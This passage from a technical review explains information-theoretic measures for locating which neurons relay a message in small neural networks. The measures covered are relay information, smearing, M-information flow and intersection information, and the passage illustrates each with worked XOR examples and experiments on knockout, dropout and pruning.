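In the encrypted layer, the first neuron equals M XOR Z and the second equals Z. The network recovers M by computing (M XOR Z) XOR Z = M. Z alone carries no information about M, so the first neuron scores I(M; M | Z) = 1 bit. M XOR Z alone carries none either, so the second neuron also scores 1 bit. The pair again scores I(M; M) = 1 bit.

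In the mixing layer, the first neuron equals M, the second equals N, and the output is M XOR N. If N is known, the output determines M, so the first neuron's score is I(M; M XOR N | N) = 1 bit. The second neuron's score is zero because M is already known from the first. The pair's score is I(M; M XOR N) = 0, because when N is unknown, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of M.

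| Layer | First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Score of the first | Score of the second | Score of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copying | M | M | M | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| encrypted | M XOR Z | Z | M | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| mixing | M | N | M XOR N | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

### Duplicates and joint codes

As the copying layer shows, a set may score zero only because a neuron outside it relays the same information. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019) rejected a definition that conditions on all the other connections because it also misses duplicated messages. Hintze and Adami did not expect redundant sets to be prominent in many networks, but their digit experiments suggest that many neurons in an ordinarily trained network are redundant.

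The encrypted layer is the opposite case. Neither neuron alone has any mutual information with the class, so a probe on a single neuron would find nothing, but relay information assigns the full bit to each. Such codes do occur, at least in small evolved networks. In *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2021) used simulated evolution to produce networks of logic gates that repeat a series of bits after various delays. In one network that did this perfectly, an output was the XOR of two memory nodes, and neither node alone had any information about that output. They compare this to a one-time pad, a cipher whose messages can't be read without a random key, and report that such encryption was not rare.

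Instead of relay information, Bohm and colleagues measured fragmentation, the size of the smallest set of nodes that predicts a variable, without conditioning on the other nodes. Fragmentation is 1 in the copying layer, where each neuron predicts the output by itself, and 2 in the encrypted layer. When several sets predict a variable equally well, the researchers examine the network's connections to see which sets could have caused it, though this was not always conclusive. Their method thus finds both of the duplicate neurons, each of which has zero relay information.

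The scores of single neurons also need not add up to the information the neurons relay together. They add up to zero in the copying layer and to two bits in the encrypted layer, although the pair relays one bit in both. In a network without errors, the score of R is its unique information plus its synergy with 0, so adding the scores of R and 0 counts the synergy twice.

### Smaller sets with higher scores

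Hintze and Adami write that "a smaller subset cannot have more information than its superset", and their greedy search, which removes neurons from R one at a time, relies on this. The mixing layer is a counterexample if "information" means relay information, because the first neuron alone has one bit and the pair has zero. Moving the second neuron from R to 0 makes N known, so the class can then be determined from the output.

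The proof in their Appendix A concerns another quantity, I(output; set), the mutual information between the output and a set of neurons. Adding a neuron Y to a set S changes it according to the identity

I(output; S, Y) = I(output; S) + I(output; Y | S).

The last term cannot be negative, so a larger set never has less information about the output. From this Hintze and Adami derive that, without redundancy, if removing one neuron loses less information than removing any other, removing a group of the others cannot lose even less. But I(output; set) leaves out the input and does not condition on the rest of the layer. In the mixing layer it is zero for each neuron alone and one bit for the pair, so it rises where relay information falls. In the copying layer, one neuron has the same one bit about the output as the pair, so removing a duplicate loses nothing by the appendix's measure, but relay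 information drops from one bit to zero.

The error matters little for an accurate network. Relay information in its simpler form equals H(output | 0) − H(output | input, 0). Moving neurons from R to 0 never raises the first entropy, so the score can rise only if the second entropy falls. The second entropy can fall by at most H(output | input), which measures how much the network's answers vary among images of the same class. In the mixing layer this limit is one bit, because the network performs at chance, giving each answer to half of the images in each class. For a ten-class network with 96 percent accuracy, the limit is at most 0.37 bits. For a network that never errs it is zero, so a subset cannot score higher than its superset.

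In a network like the mixing layer, clustering can even make relay information negative. Suppose a single neuron encodes both M and N in four activation levels, and the two clusters preserve only N. Input and output share no information overall, but they share one bit once N is known, so the definition gives 0 − 1 = −1 bit. As with any co-information, a negative value means synergy exceeds redundancy.

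If the input were the image instead of its label, a subset could never score higher than its superset. The image determines the output, so the simpler form would become H(output | 0), which can only fall or stay the same as 0 grows. Each neuron in the mixing layer would then score one bit, and so would the pair. But the second neuron's bit would come from relaying N, so the measure would no longer track only information about the class.

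## Searching for the relay neurons and testing them by removal

Relay information is calculated for one set of neurons at a time, and a layer of just 20 hidden neurons has 1,048,575 nonempty sets. Hintze and Adami therefore use a greedy search, which takes the best available step each time without revisiting earlier ones. To test the result, they remove sets of neurons and measure how much worse the network becomes at recognizing each numeral.

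### Removing one neuron at a time

The search starts with all 20 neurons in the relay set R and none in 0, the set of all other neurons. It moves one neuron from R to 0, calculates the relay information of the 19 neurons left in R, and puts the neuron back. After trying this with every neuron, it permanently moves the one whose removal left R with the most relay information. Each later round repeats the process with the neurons still in R. The rounds take 20, 19, 18 and so on down to 1 calculation, or 210 in all.

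The search produces an order of removal and one candidate relay set of each size. Hintze and Adami run it separately for each numeral, using the relay information about that numeral as the score. In a network without errors, the relay information of R is the uncertainty about the class that remains once the states of the neurons in 0 are known. Each round therefore moves the neuron that adds the least to the information 0 already contains about the class.

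The pseudocode in both the preprint and the journal version of Hintze and Adami's paper differs from this description. It selects the neuron whose removal leaves R with the minimum score, which would discard the most important neuron first. The text specifies the maximum, and the search makes sense only that way.

### How redundant neurons mislead the search

Suppose that half of the images show a circle and half a square, and that one image in four is dark, whatever its shape. A network names both the shape and the shade without error. Neurons A and B both encode the shape, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Neuron C encodes the shade, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The relay information of each set is then:

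| Neurons in R | Relay information |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1.81 bits |
| A and B | 1 bit |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.81 bits |
| C | 0.81 bits |
| A, or B | 0 |

The first round removes C, because A and B together have the highest score of any pair. That leaves only A and B for the second round, and each scores zero alone, although C alone would have scored 0.81 bits. No search that only removes neurons could find both the best pair and the best single neuron in this example, because the best pair does not contain C.

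Hintze and Adami describe a different failure, using an example in which three neurons in a layer of ten relay the information and two others duplicate it. Once R contains only these five, removing any one of them loses no information, so the search may end with either group. A search that followed every tied option would find both groups but take much longer, and they did not try it.

Their description fits the mutual information between a set and the output, which is the quantity in their proof, better than it fits relay information. The two quantities give opposite results for the copying layer, where both neurons hold the class M, and the encrypted layer, where one neuron holds M XOR Z and the other holds Z:

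| Layer | Loss of relay information: first removal | Second removal | Loss of information about the output: first removal | Second removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copying | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| encrypted | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

### Scores for single neurons

In every case in this table, one of the two neurons appears to contribute nothing, and which one it is depends only on the order of removal. Hintze and Adami therefore add up the losses. If ΔI(k) is the relay information lost at the kth removal, the aggregated relay information of the nth neuron to leave is

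I_A(n) = ΔI(1) + ΔI(2) + … + ΔI(n).

In the copying layer, this gives each of the two neurons one bit. In the encrypted layer, the first neuron dropped still gets zero. The sum also always gives the last neuron the total. If 20 neurons each relayed an equal and independent share, the first one dropped would score a twentieth of the total and the last would score all of it. A high aggregated score therefore shows that a neuron was dropped late in the search, not necessarily that it relays a large share.

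Essentiality is the relay information lost when a neuron is the first one removed from the full layer. Hintze and Adami write that it is zero for a redundant neuron. But their formula gives one bit for each neuron in the copying layer and zero for each neuron in the encrypted layer. In an accurate network, the formula gives roughly the information that the neuron alone has about the class. The pseudocode would reverse the two layers' values, matching the description, because it conditions on 0 as it was before the neuron moved. A low essentiality could therefore mean either that other neurons duplicate this one or that it carries information only jointly with others.

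### A control network with known relays

Nobody knows the true relays of an ordinary trained network, so Hintze and Adami built a control network whose relays they did know. They trained ten small networks, each with two hidden neurons and one output, each to tell a different numeral from the other nine. Once these reached 98 percent accuracy, they combined them, without further training, into a composite network with 20 hidden neurons and ten outputs. All weights between one numeral's hidden neurons and another numeral's output are zero, so only two hidden neurons can affect each output. They compared this network with the ordinary 20-neuron network, which had learned all ten numerals at once in 43 passes through the training images.

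The composite network separates the routes but not the information. A 1 looks somewhat like a 7, so the two neurons for 1 may also hold information about whether the image shows a 7, even though they have no connection to the output for 7.

In the composite network, aggregated relay information identified the correct pair for every numeral, apart from some sampling noise. One other neuron had a high score for the numeral 1, but its essentiality for that numeral was zero. In the ordinary network, the high scores were scattered over the layer without clear modules, and many neurons with high aggregated scores had low essentiality. Hintze and Adami take this as a sign of redundancy. If they calculated essentiality by the formula in their text, the low essentiality would instead mean that single neurons hold little information about a numeral and relay it mainly in combination.

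To check the greedy search, Hintze and Adami also scored every possible set in both networks. This took about 24 hours on a desktop computer, while the greedy search took about 30 seconds for all ten numerals. Fewer than 0.9 percent of the sets had more relay information than the set the greedy search chose. They conclude that the search finds the correct set in almost all cases, but this percentage alone shows only that it comes close to the best set. There are 184,756 possible sets of ten neurons, and 0.9 percent of these is more than 1,600.

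### Knocking out the relay sets

A high score is only a statistic, so the next step is to intervene. In a neuron knockout, the researcher sets a neuron's activation to zero for every image, which has the same effect on the output as deleting the neuron. Hintze and Adami also considered a random activation, which would send noise to the output neurons. A constant activation of 1 would change nothing for a neuron that is always at 1, but could change a great deal for one that is always at −1. Setting the activation to zero can also damage the output, even when the neuron carries no information.

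Knocking out neurons one at a time can miss redundant relays, such as the three pairs in the artificial 24-component system of *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026). Hintze and Adami avoid this problem by knocking out whole sets of neurons at once.

Larger sets of neurons usually relay more information and also do more damage when removed, so a simple correlation between relay information and damage would be misleading. Hintze and Adami therefore fitted a linear regression that predicts damage from both set size and relay information. They report that relay information explains at least 75 percent of the variance in damage in the composite network and at least 45 percent in the ordinary one. Set size may account for part of these percentages because the regression includes both predictors, but relay information was the stronger predictor.

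There is good reason to expect such a relationship. *Shannon observables* (2025) points out that once a neuron's activation is constant, later layers can have at most the information in the other neurons. The relay information of R is the part that the other neurons cannot supply. In an error-free network with binary neurons, knocking out R must therefore reduce the output's information about the class by at least that amount.

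The actual loss may be greater. Relay information depends on what an ideal decoder could learn from the remaining neurons, but the network still uses output weights trained with all 20 neurons present, which may work poorly with fewer. Hintze and Adami attribute the weaker relationship in the ordinary network to the spread of information over many neurons. Their explanation is plausible because removing a few neurons disturbs sums on which every numeral depends.

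### Whether the search would work on 1,000 neurons

A layer of 1,000 neurons would require 500,500 calculations, about half as many as the exhaustive search of 20 neurons. Hintze and Adami therefore conjecture that searching such a layer would take no more than 24 hours, which assumes that each calculation takes no longer in the larger layer. An efficient program could come close to that by storing a label for each image's pattern in 0 and combining it with the neuron under test.

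The number of images is a more serious limit. If M patterns occur in N images, the usual estimate of the error in the entropy is

(M − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

With 60,000 images, this is about 0.0001 bits for ten patterns and more than 12 bits for 2²⁰ patterns. The estimate for the 20-neuron network is safe if, as Hintze and Adami measured, its patterns have only as much entropy as ten equally common ones. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, and a few unhelpful neurons would spoil the estimate.

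Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 neurons respond to details such as slant and thickness. Each is active for half of the images, independently of the others and of the class. They relay nothing about the class, so the search should move them to set 0 first. But 30 such neurons have more than a billion possible patterns, so almost every image will have its own. Counting frequencies then makes set 0 appear to identify the class of every image, and the estimated relay information of the other 970 neurons falls to nearly zero. Their true relay information is unchanged, but the search can no longer rank them. So even if the running time is manageable, 60,000 images would not be enough unless the layer's activity were extremely repetitive.

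### Smearing and fragmentation

The scattered scores in the ordinary network are an example of smearing, in which each function is spread over many neurons that also serve other functions. In *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018) measured smearing in networks that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. They calculated how much information each of ten internal neurons held about the block's size, location and direction, beyond what the sensors showed at that moment.

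The overlap between two concepts in one neuron is the smaller of the two amounts of information. For example, a neuron might have 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about location and 0.3 about size. The three pairs overlap by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 bits, so the neuron's smearing is 0.7 bits. A neuron that holds information about only one concept has a smearing of zero. If M_ji is the information that neuron i holds about concept j, the total for the network is

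S_N = Σ_i Σ_{j>k} min(M_ji, M_ki).

A companion measure, S_C, compares pairs of neurons for each concept in the same way, which shows how far each concept is spread across neurons.

The study compared networks of logic gates, LSTMs and plain recurrent networks, with 400 simulated populations of each kind. The logic-gate networks kept the concepts in fewer, more distinct neurons. The other two kinds smeared them, which the study links to greater vulnerability to sensor noise. Hintze and Adami later attributed smearing to backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting weights using the gradient of the error. But backpropagation cannot be the only cause, because the 2018 study used simulated evolution to produce all three kinds of network.

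Smearing measures how much the functions overlap. Fragmentation, the size of the smallest set of neurons that predicts a variable, measures how many neurons it takes to read one function. Bohm and colleagues test sets in order of size, starting with the smallest, and can stop at the first one that predicts the variable well enough. In a layer of 20 neurons, this would take at most 1,350 tests if three neurons were enough, but up to 616,665 if ten were needed. Their networks had eight memory nodes, which form only 255 sets.

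In four of their networks that repeated earlier inputs perfectly, the outputs had fragmentations of one to three. One network with a fragmentation of two used encryption to create a delay. One node held the XOR of an input and the next input, and another held the next input alone. The XOR of these two nodes restored the first input a few steps after it had arrived. Such solutions were less robust to mutation. Among networks that performed the block-catching task perfectly, those with more connections in their information flow lost more performance when randomly mutated.

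### Dropout and adversarial images

If smearing makes networks fragile, less smeared networks should be harder to fool. Sardar, Khan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, using digit networks that again had 20 hidden neurons. They varied dropout, which switches off a random fraction of neurons at each training step so that the network does not rely too much on any of them. They trained 100 networks at each dropout rate, all to at least 96 percent accuracy.

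Sardar and colleagues then tested the networks on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors. The fast gradient sign method changes each pixel by an amount ε in whichever direction increases the network's error. They used seven values of ε from 0 to 0.3, on a scale where pixels range from 0 to 1. They measured robustness as a network's average accuracy over the seven values, with all 10,000 test images at each. To measure smearing, they applied the 2018 formula to each neuron's aggregated relay information about each numeral.

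Dropout rates of about 3.5 to 5 percent made the networks slightly harder to fool, while higher rates made them easier to fool. Dropout also increased smearing over a wide range of rates, and the more smeared networks were less robust. The difference in smearing was statistically significant (p = 0.001 at a rate of 7.5 percent and p < 10⁻⁶ at the other significant rates), as was the correlation between smearing and robustness (p < 10⁻¹⁰).

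At low rates, dropout slightly increased robustness, even though smearing usually goes with lower robustness. This may be because dropout helps in one way and harms in another. Sardar and colleagues suggest that dropout improves the features neurons detect without separating their functions. They conclude that training should aim to reduce smearing.

A second measurement seems to show the opposite. For each weight, Sardar and colleagues calculated the curvature of the error, which shows how strongly the error responds when the weight moves away from its trained value. They did this separately for each numeral, using 100 images, and then correlated the results between numerals. A high correlation means that different numerals depend on the same weights. Dropout lowered this correlation, so it separated the numerals at the level of weights even though it mixed them at the level of neurons.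 But networks with less overlap between weights tended to be easier to fool, with a correlation of 0.42 between overlap and robustness. Separating the numerals by weight therefore seems to do harm, although separating them by neuron seems to help.

The two measures capture different things, since their correlation was only 0.08. Two numerals can share a neuron but use different outgoing weights from it.

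Dropout itself may also explain both results. Sardar and colleagues pooled networks with different dropout rates when they calculated the correlations. High rates increased smearing and reduced both weight overlap and robustness, so robustness would fall with smearing and rise with weight overlap even if neither affected it. Comparing networks with the same dropout rate would remove this problem. Changing the smearing directly would be a stronger test, but they knew of no form of backpropagation that does this.

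Another difficulty is that the smearing measure depends on the size of the network, because it is a sum over all neurons and numerals. Sardar and colleagues tried hidden layers of 10 to 30 neurons and warn that the smearing values may not be comparable across these sizes. The aggregated scores in the formula also depend on the order of removal, so the result partly reflects whether the same neurons are removed late for several numerals.

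### Applications beyond the digit network

Later tests of relay information have also used small networks. Hintze and colleagues trained 12-neuron recurrent networks, 20 for each combination of three designs, two tasks and six delay settings. Just after the last input arrived, they knocked out the relay sets that the greedy search had found. Removing the set for one attribute, such as block size, damaged the network's answers about that attribute more than its answers about the others. The search thus identified sets with partly specific functions in networks with memory. None of these studies tested convolutional networks or transformers. In transformers, researchers more often replace or block activations than remove neurons.

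Another approach is to train networks so that their functions separate. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) did this in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons that steer an agent through a small grid. They gave every neuron a position and penalized strong connections between distant neurons during training. Separate groups of neurons then formed for movement along different axes. They found these groups using the weights and the correlations between activations, without calculating relay information.

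They checked the groups by setting all of a group's parameters to −50, which effectively disabled it. In one network, this reduced forward and backward moves by 83 percent. In another, it reduced upward and downward moves by 95 percent. In a network with a weaker penalty, the reductions were less even, at 91 percent for one group and 42 percent for the other. The separation also lowered the average success rate. At the point where modules appeared, the rate had fallen by 11.4 and 12.5 percent in two tasks with moving obstacles, but by only 0.8 percent in a task where the agent had to reach a key.

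For existing networks, other information measures may scale better than relay information. *Shannon observables* presents a different way to decompose information and applies it to digit classifiers and to autoencoders that compress images of faces through a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. The narrow layer had up to 128 neurons, more than six times as many as the digit network's hidden layer. Analyzing the face networks took several thousand processor-core hours.

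## Following one message from neuron to neuron

Relay information scores sets of neurons within one layer. It does not show which connections carry a message from layer to layer, and it gives each of two duplicate neurons a score of zero. Venkatesh and colleagues developed M-information flow, which improves on both points. It determines, for each connection in a network, whether information about a chosen message M passes along it. They designed it for neuroscience, where researchers often want to know the order in which information reaches different brain regions. For example, when someone recognizes a hand tool, information about the tool may reach the motor cortex before or after it reaches the area that recognizes objects.

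### Three definitions that fail

Venkatesh and colleagues model a network as a set of nodes that send values to each other in discrete time steps. Each node calculates what to send from the values it has just received and may add random numbers of its own. A node's memory counts as a connection from the node to itself. The message enters only at the first step. In a feedforward network, the nodes are neurons and each layer is one time step.

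They start from a requirement named after the game of broken telephone. If no connection carries information about M at one step, no connection may carry any at a later step, because a message that has vanished from the whole network, including its memories, cannot come back. Three natural definitions violate this requirement.

The simplest definition is that a connection carries M if the value X on it depends on M, that is, if I(M;X) > 0. Suppose node A holds M, a fair coin toss recorded as 0 or 1, and node C tosses a second coin, Z. Node B receives M XOR Z from A and Z from C, as in the encrypted layer discussed earlier. Neither value alone depends on M, so by this definition neither connection carries it. But B can combine the two values to recover M and send it on, so the next connection does carry M.

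A second definition also counts a connection if its value depends on M given the value on one other connection. This solves the first case, because M can be recovered from M XOR Z and Z together. The definition still fails if B receives three values on separate connections, M XOR Z₁ XOR Z₂, Z₁, and Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent coin tosses. Recovering M takes all three values, because any two of them together are independent of M.

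The third definition counts a connection if its value depends on M, either by itself or given the values on all the other connections. This works with any number of random bits but fails with duplicates. Suppose two connections carry M XOR Z and two carry Z. No value depends on M by itself, and each has a copy on another connection, so the other values already determine it. The definition therefore counts none of the four connections, and the message again seems to vanish, although B can still recover it.

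### Conditioning on a suitable subset

The definition that Venkatesh and colleagues accept allows any choice of other connections. A connection E carries M if

I(M; X_E | X_S) > 0

for at least one set S of other connections at the same step. The set may be empty, which covers plain dependence. In the first example, M XOR Z becomes informative given Z. In the second, M XOR Z₁ XOR Z₂ becomes informative given both random bits. In the third, it is enough to condition on one copy of Z and leave out the second copy of M XOR Z.

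To see why this definition meets the requirement, number the connections at one step from 1 to n. The information they jointly hold about M is

I(M; X₁, …, Xₙ) = I(M; X₁) + I(M; X₂ | X₁) + … + I(M; Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁).

Every term on the right is a conditional mutual information of the kind used in the definition. If no connection carries M, all the terms are zero, so the values on all the connections together are independent of M. The values at the next step depend only on these values and on fresh random numbers, so they are also independent of M. The same holds for every later step.

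Oddly, the definition implies that the connection from C in the first example carries M, although C only sent the result of a coin toss and never received anything related to M. Venkatesh and colleagues call such a node an orphan, because information about M flows out of it but not into it. They argue that no measure based on observation alone can avoid this. M XOR Z and Z are statistically interchangeable, so observations can't show which of them the network computed from M.

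M-information flow is therefore not conserved. It can start at an orphan, end at a node that discards the message, or multiply when a node sends out several copies. Standard theorems about network flows do not apply, because they assume that what enters a node also leaves it.

### The unbroken path

The main result is that if the values a node sends out depend on M, then at least one path from an input node to that node carries M on every connection.

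The proof is by contradiction. If no such path exists, we can divide the nodes into those that can be reached from the input along connections that carry M and those that cannot. No connection from the first group to the second carries M. The earliest nodes in the second group receive values only from the first group, so their outputs are independent of M. Later nodes in the second group receive values from these nodes or from the first group, so their outputs are also independent of M. This continues up to the output node, which contradicts the assumption that its values depend on M. The proof has to consider the whole boundary between the groups because tracing the message back one node at a time could end at an orphan.

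An algorithm for finding the paths starts at the output node and works backwards along connections that carry M. It follows one route as far back as possible before trying the next. Input nodes are valid, and so is any node that receives M from a valid node. The algorithm drops orphans and other dead ends as invalid. In the first example, it keeps the route through A and discards C. The search checks each connection only once, so it is fast after the researcher has determined which connections carry M.

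The guarantee holds only if the researcher observes every connection. If Z travels through a hidden node, M XOR Z looks like pure noise and the observed path has a gap. The researcher can sometimes detect such a node because the observed values at one step contain information about M that the observed values at the previous step did not. Hidden nodes are a serious problem in brains, where most neurons go unrecorded, but in an artificial network researchers can record every activation.

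### Duplicates, and messages the output ignores

The definition only determines whether a connection carries M. For an amount, Venkatesh and colleagues suggest the highest value over all choices of S:

F_M(E) = max over S of I(M; X_E | X_S).

They apply this to a case in which Granger causality, an older measure of influence, points the wrong way. Granger causality measures how much one signal's past improves predictions of another signal, without reference to any particular message. Suppose that Alice sends a message M to Bob over a noisy channel. Bob sends back his estimate over a noiseless channel, Alice sends the remaining error, and they repeat this until the estimate is good. Bob's past signals predict Alice's perfectly, but the noise prevents Alice's from predicting Bob's perfectly. Granger causality is therefore greater from Bob to Alice, although the message goes from Alice to Bob.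 By contrast, the M-information flow in Alice's signals starts at its maximum and declines, while the flow in Bob's grows as his estimate improves.

The same formula works for neurons, with activations in place of the values on connections. The table compares its results with relay information for the three earlier two-neuron layers and for a fourth layer, in which the output does not depend on the message. M, Z and N are independent coin tosses.

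| Layer | First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Relay information of each neuron | M-information flow of each neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copying | M | M | M | 0 and 0 | 1 bit and 1 bit |
| encrypted | M XOR Z | Z | M | 1 bit and 1 bit | 1 bit and 1 bit |
| mixing | M | N | M XOR N | 1 bit and 0 | 1 bit and 0 |
| ignoring | M | N | N | 0 and 0 | 1 bit and 0 |

The measures differ in the copying layer because M-information flow can leave the duplicate out of S, whereas relay information always conditions on the duplicate. They differ in the ignoring layer because the formula for M-information flow does not contain the output, so the first neuron gets a full bit just for holding M.

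The version for connections partly makes up for this. If the first neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its connection always carries the value zero and therefore no information. The path search also discards routes that never reach the output. But two connections may bring the same information to a node that uses only one of them, and both then lie on a path. Venkatesh and colleagues note that distinguishing such cases may require an intervention.

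### Predicting the effect of pruning

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, tested how well M-information flow predicts the effects of changing a network. They hoped the method would eventually help choose targets for brain stimulation, but they tested it on artificial networks because these are much easier to record and edit. They trained small networks on biased data and followed two messages in each: the correct label, which the network should use, and a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, which it should not.

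A neuron in such a network sends the same activation along all its outgoing connections, and each connection multiplies it by its own weight. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore calculated the flow for each neuron, then scored each outgoing connection by multiplying that flow by the absolute value of the connection's weight, which they describe as a heuristic.

To estimate how much information a set of neurons holds about a message, they trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to predict the message from the activations. If the message has two equally common values and the classifier is right with probability a on new examples, the neurons hold at least

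1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) bits.

An accuracy of 90 percent implies at least 0.53 bits, and an accuracy of 50 percent gives a lower limit of zero. The conditional information of a neuron given a set S is the estimate for the neuron and S together, minus the estimate for S alone. This difference is not a lower limit, because subtracting too low a number makes it too high. It can also be negative if adding the neuron lowers the classifier's accuracy, in which case it is set to zero.

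They used three datasets:

- The synthetic data had three input features. Two of them were informative about the label only for one value of the attribute.
- The census data came from the United States in 1994. The label was whether a person earned at least $50,000, and the attribute was sex. Venkatesh and colleagues selected 10,600 records so that about two thirds of the men and one third of the women had high incomes.
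- The numeral data came from MNIST. The label separated 4s and 9s from 5s and 8s, and the attribute was whether the numeral was odd or even. There were twice as many 9s as 4s and twice as many 8s as 5s.

The networks had one or two hidden layers of three neurons for the first two datasets and five hidden layers of six neurons for the numerals. Venkatesh and colleagues trained 100 networks of each kind from different initial weights. They removed one connection at a time and measured the change in accuracy and bias (how well the network's answers predicted the attribute). A negative correlation in the table means that removing connections with more flow caused larger drops in accuracy or bias.

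| Networks | Label flow and accuracy: earlier connections | Final connections | Attribute flow and bias: earlier connections | Final connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| synthetic | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.47 | −0.03 |
| census, one hidden layer | −0.77 | −0.11 | −0.52 | −0.18 |
| census, two hidden layers | −0.57 and −0.51 | −0.04 | −0.62 and −0.48 | −0.10 |
| numerals | −0.19 to −0.02 | +0.03 | −0.09 to +0.03 | +0.12 |

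Label flow accounts for about 59 percent of the variation in the effect in the best case (0.77 squared), but less than 4 percent in the numeral networks. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that removing a single connection from a network of that size has little effect. They say the results for the final connections are weak because two output neurons encode the same yes-or-no answer and each connection reaches only one of them.

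Even the strong correlations partly reflect the size of the weights, because a connection's score includes its weight and removing a large weight tends to change the output more, whatever information the connection carries. A comparison with the weights alone would show how much the information adds, but the study does not report one.

A second experiment is better evidence, because part of it did not use the weights. Venkatesh and colleagues ranked neurons by the ratio of attribute flow to label flow and gradually reduced the outgoing weights of those with the highest ratios. They did the same for individual connections and whole paths. In the synthetic networks, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points on average, while accuracy fell by 2 points. When they used the inverse ratio, accuracy eventually fell and bias rose.

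For the smaller census network, they also pruned neurons or connections at random. Compared with random pruning, the first ratio gave a better trade-off between bias and accuracy, and the inverse ratio gave a worse one. The flows therefore contained useful information about where to intervene, at least in networks with three neurons per layer. In the census networks, pruning neurons worked better than pruning individual connections.

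The label and the attribute are also not independent in the census and numeral data. In the census sample, a person's income group is enough to guess their sex correctly two times in three. A perfectly accurate network would therefore still be biased by this measure, and removing all the bias would reduce accuracy. Venkatesh and colleagues warned in their original paper that the flows of two dependent messages are hard to separate, and advised experimenters to make the messages independent where possible. Only the synthetic data met this condition.

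### Why no general guarantee is possible

Venkatesh and colleagues also give two counterexamples showing that the flow cannot always predict the effect of an intervention. One is the idle neuron discussed earlier, which can have a large flow even though removing it changes nothing.

In the other, a neuron with no flow controls whether the message reaches the next neuron. One neuron holds M, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Another holds W, which is independent of M and is 0 or −2 with equal probability. The next neuron computes max(0, M + W), so its activation equals M when W is 0 but is always 0 when W is −2. Its output has about 0.31 bits of information about M.

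W carries no information about M, whether or not one knows the first neuron's activation, so its M-information flow is zero. Its relay information score is also zero, because the first neuron already determines M. But setting W to zero opens the gate permanently and raises the output's information about M from 0.31 bits to one bit. If M were a protected attribute, pruning W would have made the network more biased.

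### Intersection information

*Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* (Pica, Piasini and colleagues, 2017) introduces a measure that does include the output, called intersection information. It was designed for experiments in which an animal perceives a stimulus S and makes a choice C while researchers record a neural response R. Intersection information is the part of R's information about S that also informs C. For an artificial classifier, S would be the correct label, R the activation of one or more neurons, and C the network's answer.

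The measure uses redundancy, for which Pica and colleagues chose a definition that Bertschinger and colleagues had proposed in 2014. To find the redundancy of A and B about a target Y, consider every joint distribution q in which A and Y are related exactly as in the data, and so are B and Y. Only the relationship between A and B may vary. The redundancy is the highest co-information among these distributions:

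Red(Y: A, B) = max over q of [I_q(A;B) − I_q(A;B|Y)].

Intersection information is the smaller of two redundancies:

II(S;R;C) = min{Red(C: S, R), Red(S: R, C)}.

The first term alone would not be enough. Suppose S and R are independent coin tosses and C is 1 only if both are 1. S and R each provide 0.31 bits about C, and by this definition all of that is redundant. But R has no information about the stimulus, so it cannot have contributed any stimulus information to the choice. The second term is zero in this case, because the redundancy of R and C about S can never exceed the information R alone provides about S.

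Intersection information is never larger than the information between any two of the three variables, and adding neurons to R never reduces it. In the copying layer, each neuron scores one bit. In the encrypted layer, each neuron scores zero because neither carries information about M by itself, but the pair scores one bit. All neurons in the mixing and ignoring layers score zero because the output is independent of M. The measure thus detects duplicates and excludes messages that do not reach the output, but it misses joint codes unless the researcher tests the neurons together.

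Pica and colleagues applied it to recordings from 299 neurons in the somatosensory cortex of rats that distinguished textures with their whiskers. They compared precise spike timing with spike rate. Both held similar amounts of information about the texture, 0.009 bits for timing and 0.0085 for rate, but the intersection information was 0.007 bits for timing and 0.003 for rate. About 80 percent of the texture information in spike timing therefore also informed the rat's choice, compared with about 30 percent for spike rate.

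The comparison was possible because the rats were right only 77 percent of the time. If an animal or network never makes a mistake, C always equals S, so all the information R carries about the stimulus is also information about the choice. Intersection information then equals the mutual information between R and S. For an accurate digit classifier, it would therefore add little to the mutual information between each neuron and the class.

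Intersection information still cannot distinguish a relay from an idle copy, so Pica and colleagues recommend combining it with direct stimulation.

They also suggest replacing the choice with the activity of another neuron or region, which would measure how much stimulus information passes from one to the other. A related measure, feature-specific information transfer, measures information about a single stimulus feature that is present in the receiver's current activity and the sender's earlier activity, but not in the receiver's own past activity. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2025) include it in *MINT*, their software for neuroscientists.

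### Calculations and samples

As a layer gets larger, the computation required grows much faster for some measures than for others. In a layer of 20 neurons, scoring each neuron separately with intersection information takes 20 calculations, each of which includes a search for the best distribution q. The greedy search for relay information takes 210 calculations. M-information flow requires the joint information of the message with every possible set of neurons, and a layer of 20 has 1,048,575 such sets. The largest networks in the pruning experiment have six neurons per layer, which gives only 63 sets per layer.

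The original version for connections takes even more computation. A fully connected network of N nodes has N² connections at each step, and so 2 to the power of N² sets of connections. Venkatesh and colleagues consider this impractical beyond five or six nodes. Sparse networks are easier, and their example is the brain's reward network, which has 11 nodes but only 17 of the 121 possible connections.

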